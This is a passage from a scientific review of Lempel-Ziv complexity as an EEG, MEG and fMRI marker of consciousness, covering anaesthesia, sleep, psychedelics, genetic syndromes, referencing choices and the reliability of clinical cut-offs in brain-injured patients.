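| Before anaesthesia | Awake | Low | 1.0 to 1.1 | High |
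| Sevoflurane alone | Anaesthetised | High | 0.70 to 0.80 | Low |
| With prefrontal carbachol | Awake | Low | 1.0 | Low |
| With parietal carbachol | No sign of waking | Low | 0.97 | Low |
| With prefrontal noradrenaline | No sign of waking | Low | 0.95 | Low |
| With parietal noradrenaline | No sign of waking | Low | 0.93 | Low |

LZ rose significantly whether or not the rats woke up. At the frontal electrode, it rose by 0.29 in the rats that woke and by 0.14 to 0.19 in the other groups. With noradrenaline, frontal LZ recovered only a little more than half of its loss under sevoflurane. Parietal LZ, however, was not significantly below its pre-anaesthesia level after any of the four treatments. Connectivity also failed to track waking, because it stayed low in rats that were moving about.

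These results are a serious problem for using LZ to detect wakefulness, but they don't show that LZ differs from spectral measures. LZ and slow-wave power changed together in every condition, and both followed EEG activation rather than the rats' behaviour. Pal and colleagues suggest that complexity may follow acetylcholine more closely than behaviour, since acetylcholine rose in the cortex after all four treatments, most strongly after prefrontal carbachol. They did not measure the aperiodic slope, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the slope would have predicted waking better.

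The team judged wakefulness from spontaneous movement, and the sealed chamber prevented them from testing responses to touch or sound. Rats with an activated EEG and no movement might still have been having experiences, as people do in REM sleep. LZ could then have tracked experience even though it didn't track behaviour. The study can't settle this, because rats can't report whether they had experiences.

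### Children with unusual waking rhythms

In healthy sleep, slow waves, slope and LZ change together, so almost any of them will separate sleep from waking. Two rare genetic conditions weaken that link. Angelman syndrome usually results from missing DNA on chromosome 15, and affected children have large delta waves even when they are awake and responsive. Children with Dup15q syndrome have extra copies of the same stretch of DNA, and their EEG contains strong beta activity that can continue into non-REM sleep.

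*Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* used these conditions to test whether entropy measures only reflect slow-wave power. If they do, they should fail to distinguish waking from non-REM sleep when slow waves are present in both. The researchers analysed 43 recordings from 34 children with Angelman syndrome, 11 from children with Dup15q and 37 from typically developing children. Every recording included both states.

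The team trained classifiers to separate waking from sleep in Angelman syndrome, then applied them unchanged to the other two groups. One set used absolute or relative power in six frequency bands. Another used single-channel entropy measures, including LZ, context-tree weighting, multiscale entropy and permutation entropy. Two more sets used connections between channels, measured from either the timing of rhythms or shared rank-order patterns.

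The table shows results for classifiers that combined each set of measures into a few weighted sums. Each value is the probability that the classifier ranks a random waking recording above a random sleeping one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Group | Entropy | Absolute power | Relative power | Entropy-based connections | Rhythm-based connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelman (training) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
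| Typical development | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Dup15q | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The team also ran the analysis with a different way of selecting measures, for 18 comparisons in all. Entropy had the higher value in every one, significantly so in 12. When the team instead trained the classifiers on typically developing children, entropy was again significantly better in every comparison involving Angelman syndrome.

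This result is the strongest evidence against the claim that complexity is redundant. In the other studies, slow activity and loss of wakefulness mostly occurred together, or LZ and slow waves changed together. In this study, a rule learned from brains with abnormal slow waves still worked in brains with normal rhythms and in brains with abnormal fast rhythms.

The advantage is less general than the 12 significant results suggest. Six of them concern connections between channels, and in the typically developing children the rhythm-based classifier was mostly wrong. Four more come from the Angelman recordings used for training, although cross-validation within that group gave similar values. For single channels in the two new groups, entropy was significantly better than power in only two of eight comparisons. In most of the others, both classifiers were close to perfect, which left little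 room for a difference.

Six individual measures scored at least 0.90 in all three groups. Four were permutation entropies with different delays, and two were entropy-based connections between distant electrodes. Neither LZ nor any spectral measure reached that level in every group, so the study is better evidence for permutation entropy than for LZ.

The choice of spectral measures also matters. The team did not include the aperiodic slope, which might have worked better than band power in Angelman syndrome because FOOOF can remove a delta peak before estimating the slope. The power measures stopped at 32 Hz, while the shortest permutation-entropy delay covered roughly 16 to 40 Hz. The permutation entropies used runs of three samples, which ties them closely to the spectrum, so they could have succeeded just by summarising it better than six bands did.

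The researchers partly answered this last objection by using the method of Mediano and colleagues on the Angelman recordings. They split the change in permutation entropy between waking and sleep into a spectral part, due to amplitudes, and a non-spectral part, due to phases and their interaction with amplitudes. The non-spectral part was significantly larger at two of the five delays, which correspond to about 16 to 40 Hz and 2 to 5 Hz, with moderate effects of about 0.6 standard deviations. Changes in the spectrum therefore explain less than half of the average difference at those two delays. The non-spectral part was not significantly larger at the other three.

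Muscle activity and eye movements are also a concern, because they would distinguish waking from sleep in all three groups regardless of brain rhythms. In the Dup15q group, the researchers used signs of blinks, eye movements and muscle activity to identify waking. They later removed such artefacts with ICA and filtered out frequencies above 45 Hz, but some muscle activity probably remained. Halder and colleagues' experiment with paralysed volunteers showed that muscle activity can strongly affect permutation entropy.

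Only 11 children had Dup15q. In Angelman syndrome, abnormal slow waves make sleep difficult to identify from the EEG. The study also treats non-REM sleep as unconscious. This is a rough approximation given the dream reports collected by Aamodt and colleagues, especially as the recordings from the other two groups came from N2.

### What LZ adds to the slope

LZ and slope agree best when both come from the same wide range of frequencies and the states differ greatly, as with waking and deep sleep. Much of the disagreement elsewhere arises because the slope leaves out rhythmic peaks and depends on the frequencies chosen for the fit, whereas LZ responds to the whole filtered signal. For example, LZ captures a difference between open and closed eyes that the slope misses, but this is still information about the spectrum.

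There is much less evidence that entropy captures anything beyond the spectrum. The most direct evidence among these studies comes from the split of permutation entropy in Angelman syndrome. The same split was not applied to LZ, and it would be worth doing so in those recordings, where the usual link between slow waves and sleep is weak.

None of the six studies tested whether adding LZ to the slope and the power of the main rhythms improves the classification of new people. They compared the measures against each other, which can show that one works better alone but not whether LZ would help a clinician who already has the spectrum.

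## Channels, reference, source reconstruction and spatial scale

A power spectrum describes one channel, so comparing LZ with each channel's spectrum leaves out how the channels relate to one another. That relation depends on the observable, which is the quantity used in the calculation, such as the voltage at one electrode, an estimate of activity at one place in the cortex, or the impulses of one neuron. Two observables from the same brain at the same moment can differ in complexity.

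### Single-channel and joint LZ

A small example shows what each measure responds to. Take three channels with eight symbols each. In the identical case, all three contain 01110010. In the independent case, they contain:

- Channel 1: 01110010
- Channel 2: 11010100
- Channel 3: 01100101

In the independent case, each of the eight possible combinations of three symbols occurs exactly once, so knowing two channels doesn't help predict the third.

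Interleaving the channels for joint LZ gives strings that LZ76 divides as follows:

- Identical: 0 · 001 · 111111110 · 000001 · 11000
- Independent: 0 · 1 · 011 · 110 · 11100 · 0001 · 1100001

| Measure (LZ76 count) | Identical channels | Independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| Single-channel LZ, averaged over channels | 4 | 4 |
| Joint LZ, interleaved by time point | 5 | 7 |
| Joint LZ, one whole channel after another | 5 | 8 |

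Single-channel LZ can't distinguish independent channels from identical ones, because it ignores the relation between channels. For long coin-toss sequences, it would be 1 bit per symbol in both cases. The joint entropy rate would be 1 bit per symbol for independent channels but only one third of a bit for three identical ones, since the first symbol at each instant determines the other two. With 25 identical channels, it would be 0.04 bits per symbol.

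Changing the order of concatenation raised the count from 7 to 8 for the independent channels. The parsing rule also affects the count, because LZ78 is slower to detect repetition and parses both interleaved strings into ten patterns.

With many channels, joint LZ depends mostly on which channels are active together and less on how each one changes over time. The propofol study's joint string had 62,500 symbols, and patterns in a random string of that length average about 16 symbols. With 25 channels, each time point takes up 25 symbols, so such a pattern is shorter than one time point. With three channels and 2,500 samples, an average pattern would span about four time points. Joint LZ also depends on the order in which the analyst lists the channels, because short patterns mainly link channels that are next to each other in the list.

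Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues (2017), in *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity*, used a version of joint LZ that turns each time point into one symbol from a larger alphabet, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the channels. The drawback is that this alphabet can be very large. They analysed whether each pair of channels was synchronised, and 20 channels have 190 pairs, which gives about 10⁵⁷ possible symbols. If the pattern of synchrony changes quickly, almost every time point can be a new symbol.

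Comparisons between people should use the same set of channels. Mashour and colleagues used only the 21 scalp electrodes shared by all their participants. Pal and colleagues added a group of seven rats with 30 electrodes each to measure spatial as well as temporal diversity, but artefacts reduced the group to four, with 25 to 29 usable channels.

### Volume conduction and the reference

Electrical currents spread through the brain, skull and scalp (volume conduction), so each electrode picks up a weighted mixture of many sources, and neighbouring electrodes pick up similar mixtures. This overlap lowers joint LZ even if the sources are independent. Single-channel LZ therefore describes a mixture rather than the activity of the cortex directly below the electrode.

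The reference changes the mixture again. If xᵢ is the voltage at electrode i and r the voltage at the reference, the recorded channel is xᵢ − r. With linked mastoids, r is the average of the electrodes behind the two ears, so any muscle or brain activity there enters every channel. If the electrodes pick up independent noise and the reference adds equally strong noise of its own, the joint entropy after thresholding at zero is 0.93 bits per symbol with three channels and 0.79 with 25. Without the reference noise, it would be 1 in both cases.

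With an average reference, r is the mean of all the electrodes. This reduces the influence of noise at any one electrode, but it forces the channels to sum to zero. Three channels then can't all be positive or all be negative, so only six of the eight sign combinations remain, and the joint entropy of independent noise falls to log₂ 6/3, or 0.86 bits per symbol. With 25 channels it is about 0.99. Adding channels therefore reduces the problem with the average reference, but it makes noise in a shared reference a bigger problem.

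Subtracting the channel average also removes any earlier reference, because the reference signal r is the same in every channel and cancels out. Mashour and colleagues first referenced their recordings to linked mastoids, then subtracted the average of their channels before computing joint LZ. The mastoid signal therefore doesn't affect their LZ values.

A surface Laplacian removes much of the activity that volume conduction spreads across neighbouring electrodes, but it also removes some genuine activity from deep or widespread sources.

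Trujillo, Stanfield and Vela (2017), in *The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures*, compared these references on 72-channel recordings from 22 students, who each rested for eight minutes, alternating between open and closed eyes. The fourth reference was an infinity reference, which estimates the voltage relative to a point infinitely far away.

The team measured integration and interaction complexity, not LZ. Integration is the sum of the channels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Interaction complexity is the part of the joint entropy that comes from dependence between channels. It is low when channels are fully independent or fully dependent, whereas joint LZ is highest when they are independent. But in these recordings, making the channels more independent raised interaction complexity, so joint LZ would probably have risen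 too.

The table gives results in bits for frequencies from 4 to 13 Hz.

| Reference | Integration | Interaction complexity | Complexity, eyes open minus closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked mastoids | 191.3 | 69.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 173.4 | 72.1 | 4.4 |
| Infinity | 175.0 | 71.9 | 4.5 |
| Laplacian | 154.6 | 79.7 | 2.2 |

Switching from linked mastoids to the Laplacian changed complexity by 10.7 bits, more than twice the largest difference between open and closed eyes. Complexity was higher with open eyes for every reference. The Laplacian gave the highest values but the smallest difference between open and closed eyes. In the beta band, that difference was 0.7 bits with the Laplacian and 3.5 to 4.5 bits with the other references.

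Another step did reverse the conclusion. The entropy formulas assume Gaussian data, so the team reshaped the voltages in each epoch to fit a normal distribution. Without this step, complexity was higher with closed eyes, as earlier studies had found. LZ doesn't assume Gaussian data, so this reversal need not affect it. But a result that holds across references can still depend on other steps in the pipeline.

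Trujillo and colleagues also simulated sources in a model head. Scalp values were much higher than source values and followed changes in the sources correctly only when the sources depended strongly on one another. The Laplacian tracked most of these changes best, and the team recommends it unless researchers expect deep sources. The team warns that these results may not apply to sleep or anaesthesia.

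### What source reconstruction can add

Source reconstruction is meant to undo the mixing. The analyst models how currents at each place in the brain reach the sensors, often using the person's MRI scan, and then uses the model to estimate those currents from the recordings. A beamformer, one common method, calculates sensor weights for each place that keep activity from that place and suppress activity from elsewhere as far as possible.

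Each estimate is a weighted sum of the sensor signals. If x contains the sensor signals and W the weights, the source estimates are

s = Wx

The number of linearly independent signals in s can't exceed the number in x. Sixty-two electrodes can provide estimates for 90 source locations or for 5,000, but at most 62 of these signals are linearly independent. Subtracting the average across electrodes reduces the limit to 61, and each component that ICA removes reduces it further.

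Joint LZ doesn't necessarily reveal this limit, because thresholding hides the dependence. In the example of three channels with an average reference, any two determine the third exactly, yet adding the third raises the entropy of the thresholded symbols from 1.92 to 2.58 bits per time point. A channel that adds no information to the signals can therefore still add patterns to the string. So a continued rise in joint LZ as an analyst adds source estimates is not evidence of more independent brain activity.

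Source estimates for nearby locations also remain similar because they rely on many of the same sensors. Beamformer weights depend on the recorded data, so computing them separately for two states measures a slightly different quantity in each. Using one set of weights for both states avoids this.

### Ketamine, LSD and psilocybin at the source level

Schartner and colleagues used a beamformer in their MEG study of psychedelics to estimate activity at 90 brain locations from 275 sensors. With more sensors than locations, the number of sensors was not the main limit, although estimates for neighbouring locations still overlapped.

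They computed single-channel LZ at all 90 places and averaged the values. For joint LZ, they averaged over 30 random sets of ten places, and repeating the analysis with new random sets gave almost identical results. They also divided both measures by the values for phase-randomised signals. The table gives the share of participants with higher values under the drug than under placebo, and the uncorrected p-value for the group.

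| Measure | Psilocybin (14 people) | Ketamine (19 people) | LSD (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint LZ | 79%, p = 0.154 | 100%, p = 0.001 | 87%, p = 0.002 |
| Joint LZ, phase-normalised | 86%, p = 0.197 | 100%, p = 0.002 | 80%, p = 0.018 |
| Single-channel LZ | 86%, p = 0.134 | 89%, p = 0.002 | 100%, p < 0.001 |
| Single-channel LZ, phase-normalised | 86%, p = 0.173 | 100%, p = 0.001 | 93%, p < 0.001 |

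The phase-normalised joint result for LSD would not survive correction for the number of measures tested.

The measures differed more within individuals. Schartner and colleagues counted a participant's change as large if it exceeded 0.7 standard deviations. Single-channel LZ rose this much in 57% of participants on psilocybin, 74% on ketamine and 93% on LSD. For joint LZ, the figures were 14%, 37% and 40%. With phase normalisation, no participant showed a large change in either measure. The group results for ketamine and LSD were thus consistent but small relative to the variation between two-second epochs.

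Schartner and colleagues conclude that the drugs mainly increase diversity over time rather than across space. The larger single-channel changes and the lack of a significant change in average synchrony between places support this. For ketamine, though, the group results for single-channel and joint LZ were about equally strong. The comparison is also indirect, because joint LZ combines temporal and spatial patterns. A more direct test would shift the channels in time relative to one another, which breaks the relation between channels but leaves the pattern within each almost unchanged. The difference between the original and shifted joint LZ would reflect that relation.

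The team apparently gave each channel its own random phases, so the phase-normalised joint values also reflect correlations between channels, which makes them harder to interpret.

Single-channel LZ rose mainly in occipital and parietal areas under all three drugs. Alpha power fell in similar places, so the location of the LZ increase can't be used to distinguish higher complexity from a weaker alpha rhythm, especially since dividing by surrogates doesn't fully correct for the spectrum.

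### What spatial averaging removes

Spatial coarse-graining replaces many signals with fewer averages. An electrode does this physically by summing the activity of many neurons, and an analyst does it by averaging fMRI voxels (the small volumes that make up the image) into regions. Averaging keeps what the signals share and cancels much of what differs between them.

Suppose that 1,000 neurons each produce independent noise plus a shared slow fluctuation that makes up 1% of their variance. Averaging the neurons shrinks the independent noise, so the slow fluctuation makes up 91% of the variance of the average. The average then has a far lower LZ than pure noise, even though each neuron's LZ is almost the same as that of pure noise.

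Conversely, if independent noise signals become identical, their joint LZ falls sharply, but their average is still noise. Its amplitude grows, but its LZ stays the same if the threshold comes from the same epoch. A drop in LZ at one spatial scale therefore doesn't guarantee a drop at another.

### Sleep from the scalp to single neurons

In non-REM sleep, LZ falls at most spatial scales. *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience* found that joint LZ on the scalp fell progressively from waking to the deepest stage. Using electrodes inside the brain, Schartner, Pigorini and colleagues found that joint LZ was lower in early-night non-REM sleep than in waking in every participant (*Global and local complexity of intracranial EEG decreases during NREM sleep*). Values partly recovered in later non-REM sleep and were similar to waking in REM sleep. In almost all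 cases, groups of electrodes within a single region showed the same pattern, so the drop can be measured without comparing distant parts of the brain.

Electrode location still affects the value. The same study found higher complexity in the frontal lobe. *Region-specific complexity of the intracranial EEG in the sleeping human brain* (2022) also found the highest values there during waking, using a different measure, the Higuchi fractal dimension, at 1,772 electrode locations in 38 cortical regions. Doctors place electrodes according to each patient's clinical needs, so an average over all of one patient's electrodes depends partly on their placement.

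*Lempel-Ziv complexity of cortical activity during sleep and waking in rats* (Abásolo, Simons and colleagues, 2015) compared two spatial scales using the same electrodes, which were fine wires in the frontal cortex of 11 rats. The wires recorded both the local field potential, which is the summed voltage around a wire, and the impulses of nearby neurons. In four-second epochs, LZ of the field potential was lower in non-REM sleep than in waking or REM sleep. LZ of the impulses was also lowest in non-REM sleep and was highest in waking.

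The result for impulses may largely reflect how often the neurons fired, which followed a similar order. The team wrote 1 for every two-millisecond bin with an impulse and 0 for the rest. At six impulses per second, 1.2% of the symbols are ones, which limits the entropy rate to 0.09 bits per symbol. At twelve impulses per second, the limit is 0.16. The team divided LZ by N/log₂N, which doesn't correct for this effect of firing rate. In 50 well-isolated neurons that the team examined individually, the relation between firing rate and LZ varied widely and was negative in some.

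González and colleagues attribute the drop to DOWN states, which could explain why the scales agree in sleep. Neurons fall silent together in these states, which interrupts the firing of single neurons and produces slow waves large enough to reach the scalp. There is less reason to expect the scales to agree when a change of state has no such widespread effect.

### Propofol in fMRI, and local seizures

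Varley, Luppi and colleagues (2020), in *Consciousness & Brain Functional Complexity in Propofol Anaesthesia*, used a much coarser spatial scale. They smoothed fMRI images over about 6 millimetres, divided the brain into 234 regions and kept only fluctuations between 0.008 and 0.09 Hz. They then computed joint LZ in the usual way, with the mean Hilbert amplitude as the threshold.

In one dataset of 14 volunteers, joint LZ was 0.967 awake, 0.962 under mild sedation and 0.939 under moderate sedation. In another, of 16 volunteers, it fell from 0.967 awake to 0.938 under deep sedation. The average change from waking to the deepest sedation was −0.029 in both datasets, with standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.039, and both drops were statistically significant. Varley and colleagues consider the exact match a coincidence. Because the second group was more deeply sedated, the size of the drop can't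 be used to compare depth of sedation between the datasets.

The values are too high to be estimates of the entropy rate. The scanner produced one image every two seconds, and noise with its power spread evenly across such a narrow frequency range would change symbol between consecutive images only about 13% of the time. That limits a single region's entropy rate to less than 0.6 bits per symbol. The regions were also far from independent. In waking, about 29 components explained 95% of the variance in the first dataset, and about 46 did in the second.

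The joint count misses most of this regularity because the next time point is 234 symbols away, and patterns average only about 20 symbols even in a random string of a million. The count therefore mainly reflects which regions next to each other in the list are active together, and the drop of 0.029 could understate the change in entropy rate. Sample entropy, computed separately for each region, also fell in both datasets, by 5% and 3%, which suggests that the temporal regularity of the signals increased as well.

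Complexity is thus lower under sufficiently deep propofol sedation in both scalp EEG and fMRI, but the two methods differ in time scale as well as spatial scale, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable. Agreement between their results is less certain at low doses. *Brain activity complexity has a nonlinear relation to the level of propofol* (2021) found that LZ of scalp EEG doesn't change in proportion to sedation. The drop in the fMRI data was also uneven, with most of it between mild and moderate sedation.

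A local measurement can miss a widespread change during a seizure. In one patient with generalised epilepsy, Mateos and colleagues found a clearer drop in joint LZ when they included MEG sensors over both hemispheres than when they used only those over the right. In another patient, whose seizure began in the frontal lobe, joint LZ based on synchrony around 5 Hz dropped only about 30 seconds later, after the seizure had spread and the patient had lost consciousness. Drops were also larger in MEG recordings, which covered the whole cortex, than in intracranial recordings, which covered only parts of it. Coverage could explain this result, but so could differences between the seizures, because the two types of recording came from different patients.

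## What it takes for a clinical result to survive

Seizures, sleep and anaesthesia involve large changes in brain activity, which researchers can detect with LZ even when they measure it in different ways. Clinical use is harder because a doctor has to judge one patient from one recording, and a result that holds for a group may not hold for that patient. It therefore matters which part of the result holds when the method changes.

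### Value, order, average difference and cut-off

Suppose a researcher measures LZ in three people, both awake and anaesthetised, then repeats the analysis with a filter that lets through more muscle activity. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Person | First analysis, awake | First analysis, anaesthetised | Second analysis, awake | Second analysis, anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
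| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The new filter changes every value. In each person, the same state still has the higher value, and the average difference between the states is 0.10 in both analyses. However, a cut-off of 0.55 classifies all six recordings correctly in the first analysis but labels all six as awake in the second.

No new cut-off would classify every recording correctly, because person A now scores higher under anaesthesia (0.70) than person C does awake (0.66). The filter raised LZ by 0.18 in person A but by only 0.07 in person C. Such differences cancel out when each person is compared only with themselves, but not when a doctor compares a patient with other people.

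The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, can hide this failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen recording from the more conscious state scores higher than one from the less conscious state. The AUC is still 0.89 in the second analysis because it depends only on how the recordings rank, not on the cut-off.

### Propofol in seven volunteers

In the propofol study, Schartner and colleagues tested whether their result depended on their analysis choices. In the main analysis, LZ showed a large drop during unconsciousness (more than 0.8 standard deviations of the single-epoch values) in six of the seven volunteers. Only the seventh volunteer's result depended on epoch length.

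Electrode location made little difference. When the team took all 25 electrodes from a single region (frontal, parietal, temporal or occipital), LZ was still lower during unconsciousness in every volunteer and every region. The changes in electrode number, epoch length and divisor described earlier also had little effect.

Filtering mattered more. LZ showed a large drop in six volunteers in the gamma band, and in five in each of the delta, alpha and beta bands. In the theta band (4 to 8 Hz), it showed a large drop in only one volunteer and a large rise in two. Most of the team's changes therefore preserved the order of the two states within a person, but filtering to the theta band did not.

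The team also compared LZ with delta power's share of total power, which rises as slow waves grow stronger. The table shows how many volunteers had a large difference in the expected direction, with LZ lower and the delta share higher in the more sedated state. Under mild sedation, the volunteers still responded to commands, but slowly.

| Comparison | LZ | Delta power |
|---|---|---|
| Waking and unconsciousness | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
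| Mild sedation and unconsciousness | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Waking and mild sedation | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7, with 2 in the opposite direction |

Delta power thus separated waking from unconsciousness as well as LZ did. Schartner and colleagues emphasise that LZ, unlike delta power, also distinguished waking from mild sedation. But by the same count, delta power distinguished mild sedation from unconsciousness in more volunteers than LZ did. That boundary is arguably more important to an anaesthetist, because it separates people who respond from people who don't.

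The team expected delta power and LZ to work well together, because changes in one did not correlate significantly with changes in the other. With seven people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relation.

A single LZ cut-off separated waking from unconsciousness in all seven volunteers. Even if the team had fixed that cut-off in advance, seven correct out of seven would be compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. The team also varied only one choice at a time, so a multiverse analysis is needed to test how combinations of changes affect the result.

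### Two studies of brain-injured patients

Differences between groups of brain-injured patients are smaller and harder to reproduce. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that both LZ and its rank-order version distinguished minimally conscious patients from those with unresponsive wakefulness. When values were averaged over the whole head, only the rank-order version showed a significant difference. Both versions showed significant differences at individual electrodes, but LZ did so at fewer of them.

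The published whole-head means and standard deviations for LZ are hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of 0.355. A t-test on the two groups' figures gives about 0.01, or 0.04 after correction for three comparisons. The team used a rank-based test, which can give a different result if a few patients have extreme values, but the gap is unusually wide. This p-value is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that LZ can't separate the groups.

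The team also compared complexity with scores on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), a behavioural test scored from 0 to 23. The correlation was 0.54 for the rank-order version and 0.24 for LZ. With 25 patients, the 95% confidence interval for LZ is about −0.17 to 0.58, which includes 0.54.

All 25 patients had suffered a stroke or a head injury. Maschke, Belloli and colleagues (2024), in *The role of etiology in the identification of clinical markers of consciousness*, studied a much more varied group of 260 patients at one Paris hospital. In 87, the brain had been deprived of oxygen (anoxia), for example after cardiac arrest. Another 86 had a head injury or stroke, and the others had conditions such as encephalitis or poisoning.

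The team used the same recordings to compare alpha power, the aperiodic slope and single-channel LZ. They calculated LZ from ten-second epochs, with the mean voltage as the threshold, and divided it by the value for either shuffled strings or phase-randomised signals. The table gives only the correlations with the patients' diagnosed level of consciousness that were significant after correction for the number of measures.

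| Measure | Anoxia | Head injury or stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute alpha power | 0.38 | Not significant |
| Alpha power as a share of total power | Not significant | 0.39 |
| Alpha power above the aperiodic background | 0.31 | Not significant |
| Aperiodic slope | Not significant | Not significant |
| LZ, divided by shuffled strings | Not significant | 0.34 |
| LZ, divided by phase-randomised signals | Not significant | Not significant |

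None of the measures was significantly related to diagnosis in patients with other causes of injury.

In patients with a head injury or stroke, LZ with the shuffled divisor also correlated with CRS-R scores, at 0.39. This value lies within the confidence interval for LZ in Liu and colleagues' smaller sample, so the two results are compatible even though only one was significant.

The relation between LZ and diagnosis depended heavily on the spectrum. Across all patients, LZ with the shuffled divisor correlated at 0.93 with the aperiodic slope and was higher where the slope was flatter. When the team controlled for the slope, LZ no longer correlated with diagnosis or CRS-R scores. They conclude that spectral changes explain most, but not all, of LZ's diagnostic value. LZ was still a slightly better marker than the slope, whose only significant correlation in this group was with CRS-R scores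 (0.33).

### Cause of injury and choice of method

Mixing patients with different injuries can create a difference between groups that has nothing to do with consciousness. Maschke and colleagues also measured the ratio of alpha activity between the back and front of the head. This ratio correlated with diagnosis across all patients (0.19), but not among patients whose injuries had the same cause. Patients with anoxia had lower CRS-R scores and a different distribution of alpha activity, which was enough to produce a correlation in the combined data.

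Pooling patients with different injuries can also hide a real relation. The slope showed no diagnostic value across all patients, but it correlated with CRS-R scores after head injury or stroke. *Altered periodic and aperiodic activities in patients with disorders of consciousness* found flatter slopes in minimally conscious patients than in those with unresponsive wakefulness. A different mix of injuries or a different way of fitting the slope could explain the disagreement.

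In the Paris data, the effect of the method depended on the cause of injury, so neither can simply be ranked above the other. Absolute alpha power correlated significantly with diagnosis only after anoxia, while alpha power as a share of total power did so only after head injury or stroke.

For LZ, changing either the cause of brain injury or the divisor made a significant result non-significant. This doesn't prove that the underlying correlations differ much. With about 80 patients in each group, the correlation after anoxia would have to be about 0.04 or lower to differ significantly from the 0.34 found after head injury or stroke.

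In practice, though, the cause of injury is the harder problem, because laboratories can't standardize their patients' injuries as they can a divisor. A high LZ value could even be a good sign after a head injury and a bad one after a cardiac arrest. High LZ goes with flat slopes, and among patients with anoxia, those who did not recover tended to have flatter slopes, although the difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.06). Maschke and colleagues suggest that an extremely flat slope in these patients indicates widespread death of neurons.

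### Variation over hours, days and months

For a cut-off to work, a person's value must also stay reasonably stable while their state is unchanged. *Using long-wear electroencephalography to ascertain the variability of Lempel-Ziv Complexity (LZc) measures* (Patel, 2019) tested this with portable EEG in two women at home. One, aged 74, wore the electrodes for eight days, and the other, aged 40, wore them for four. Patel used the published code from the propofol study to compute joint LZ from 19 channels in ten-second epochs.

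| State | Woman aged 74, mean LZ (SD) | Woman aged 40, mean LZ (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Waking | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.64 (0.08) |
| N1 | 0.62 (0.12) | 0.53 (0.11) |
| N2 | 0.57 (0.11) | 0.50 (0.11) |
| Deep sleep | 0.52 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.05) |
| REM sleep | 0.57 (0.14) | 0.51 (0.10) |

Waking and deep sleep ranked in the same order in both women, but the same value could correspond to a different stage in each. The older woman's average in deep sleep was about the same as the younger woman's in REM sleep.

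LZ also varied widely while the women were awake. Five-minute averages fell as low as 0.19 in one and 0.27 in the other, far below their averages in deep sleep. Patel argues that LZ may therefore not indicate a person's level of consciousness. Artefacts could plausibly explain the lowest values instead, because the women moved about freely and the processing had no step for discarding contaminated stretches. The result is still relevant to bedside use, where recordings are rarely clean, but it is weaker evidence about variation in the brain itself.

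Daily averages were much steadier, ranging from 0.65 to 0.70 in the older woman and from 0.63 to 0.65 in the younger one. The differences between days were statistically significant, but with thousands of epochs per day even a tiny difference would be. The older woman's range of 0.05 is a third of her drop from waking to deep sleep. That is too small to confuse the two states, but it could matter when a doctor is looking for a modest improvement.

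Time of day adds variation in patients too. In *Night and day variations of sleep in patients with disorders of consciousness*, permutation entropy fell from day to night in healthy people and in minimally conscious patients. The fall in patients with unresponsive wakefulness was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Judging by the published test statistics, the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes was about 1.8 in healthy people, 0.6 in minimally conscious patients and 0.5 in unresponsive ones. Comparing one patient's morning recording with another's evening recording could therefore create or hide a difference. Caffeine may matter as well, since *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* reports higher complexity after people consumed it.

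Over longer periods, researchers measure stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance between recordings that comes from lasting differences between people. *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* cites a study in which Gudmundsson and colleagues followed 15 healthy older people for two months and found intraclass correlations of 0.70 for LZ and 0.80 for relative band power. The review *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* describes good to excellent reliability over a week for several entropy measures, but lower reliability for permutation entropy.

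An intraclass correlation of 0.70 is adequate for comparing groups but leaves much uncertainty about one person. If the variation is roughly normal, two recordings of the same healthy person will differ by no more than 1.5 standard deviations of the whole group in 95% of cases. A change in a patient's LZ would have to be larger than this before a doctor could confidently attribute it to more than ordinary variation.

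### Cut-offs in another laboratory

The home recordings also allow an informal test of the propofol cut-off. Patel used the same code, epoch length, threshold and divisor as Schartner and colleagues, and almost the same sampling rate. In the propofol study, average values were roughly 0.75 or more even during unconsciousness, so the cut-off must have been higher still. Neither woman averaged more than 0.70 on any day. Judged by their daily averages, both would therefore have been classified as unconscious every day, although they were going about their ordinary lives.

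The comparison shows that sharing code and the main settings isn't enough to make a cut-off transferable, but it can't identify which difference between the studies is responsible. The home recordings had fewer channels, portable equipment and more movement, and a surface Laplacian works differently with 19 widely spaced electrodes than with 256.

Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues (2018) formally tested transfer with other measures in *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*. They trained a classifier on 249 recordings from Paris to distinguish minimally conscious patients from those with unresponsive wakefulness, then applied it to 78 patients in Liège. The Paris patients had listened to a series of tones, while the Liège patients were recorded at rest and, on average, much longer after their injuries.

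The classifier combined many EEG measures and reached an AUC of 0.78 in Liège (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.89). Single measures transferred less well. Classifiers based on alpha power performed meaningfully better than one that ignored the EEG, but a classifier that used only permutation entropy in the theta range did not.

The team also repeated the analysis within the first Paris dataset for 36 combinations of electrode number (8 to 256) and amount of data. The combined classifier's AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.77, while many single measures varied much more. The classifier was probably more stable because it relied most on the measures that changed least. This is encouraging for combined measures, but the team did not vary filters or thresholds in these analyses.

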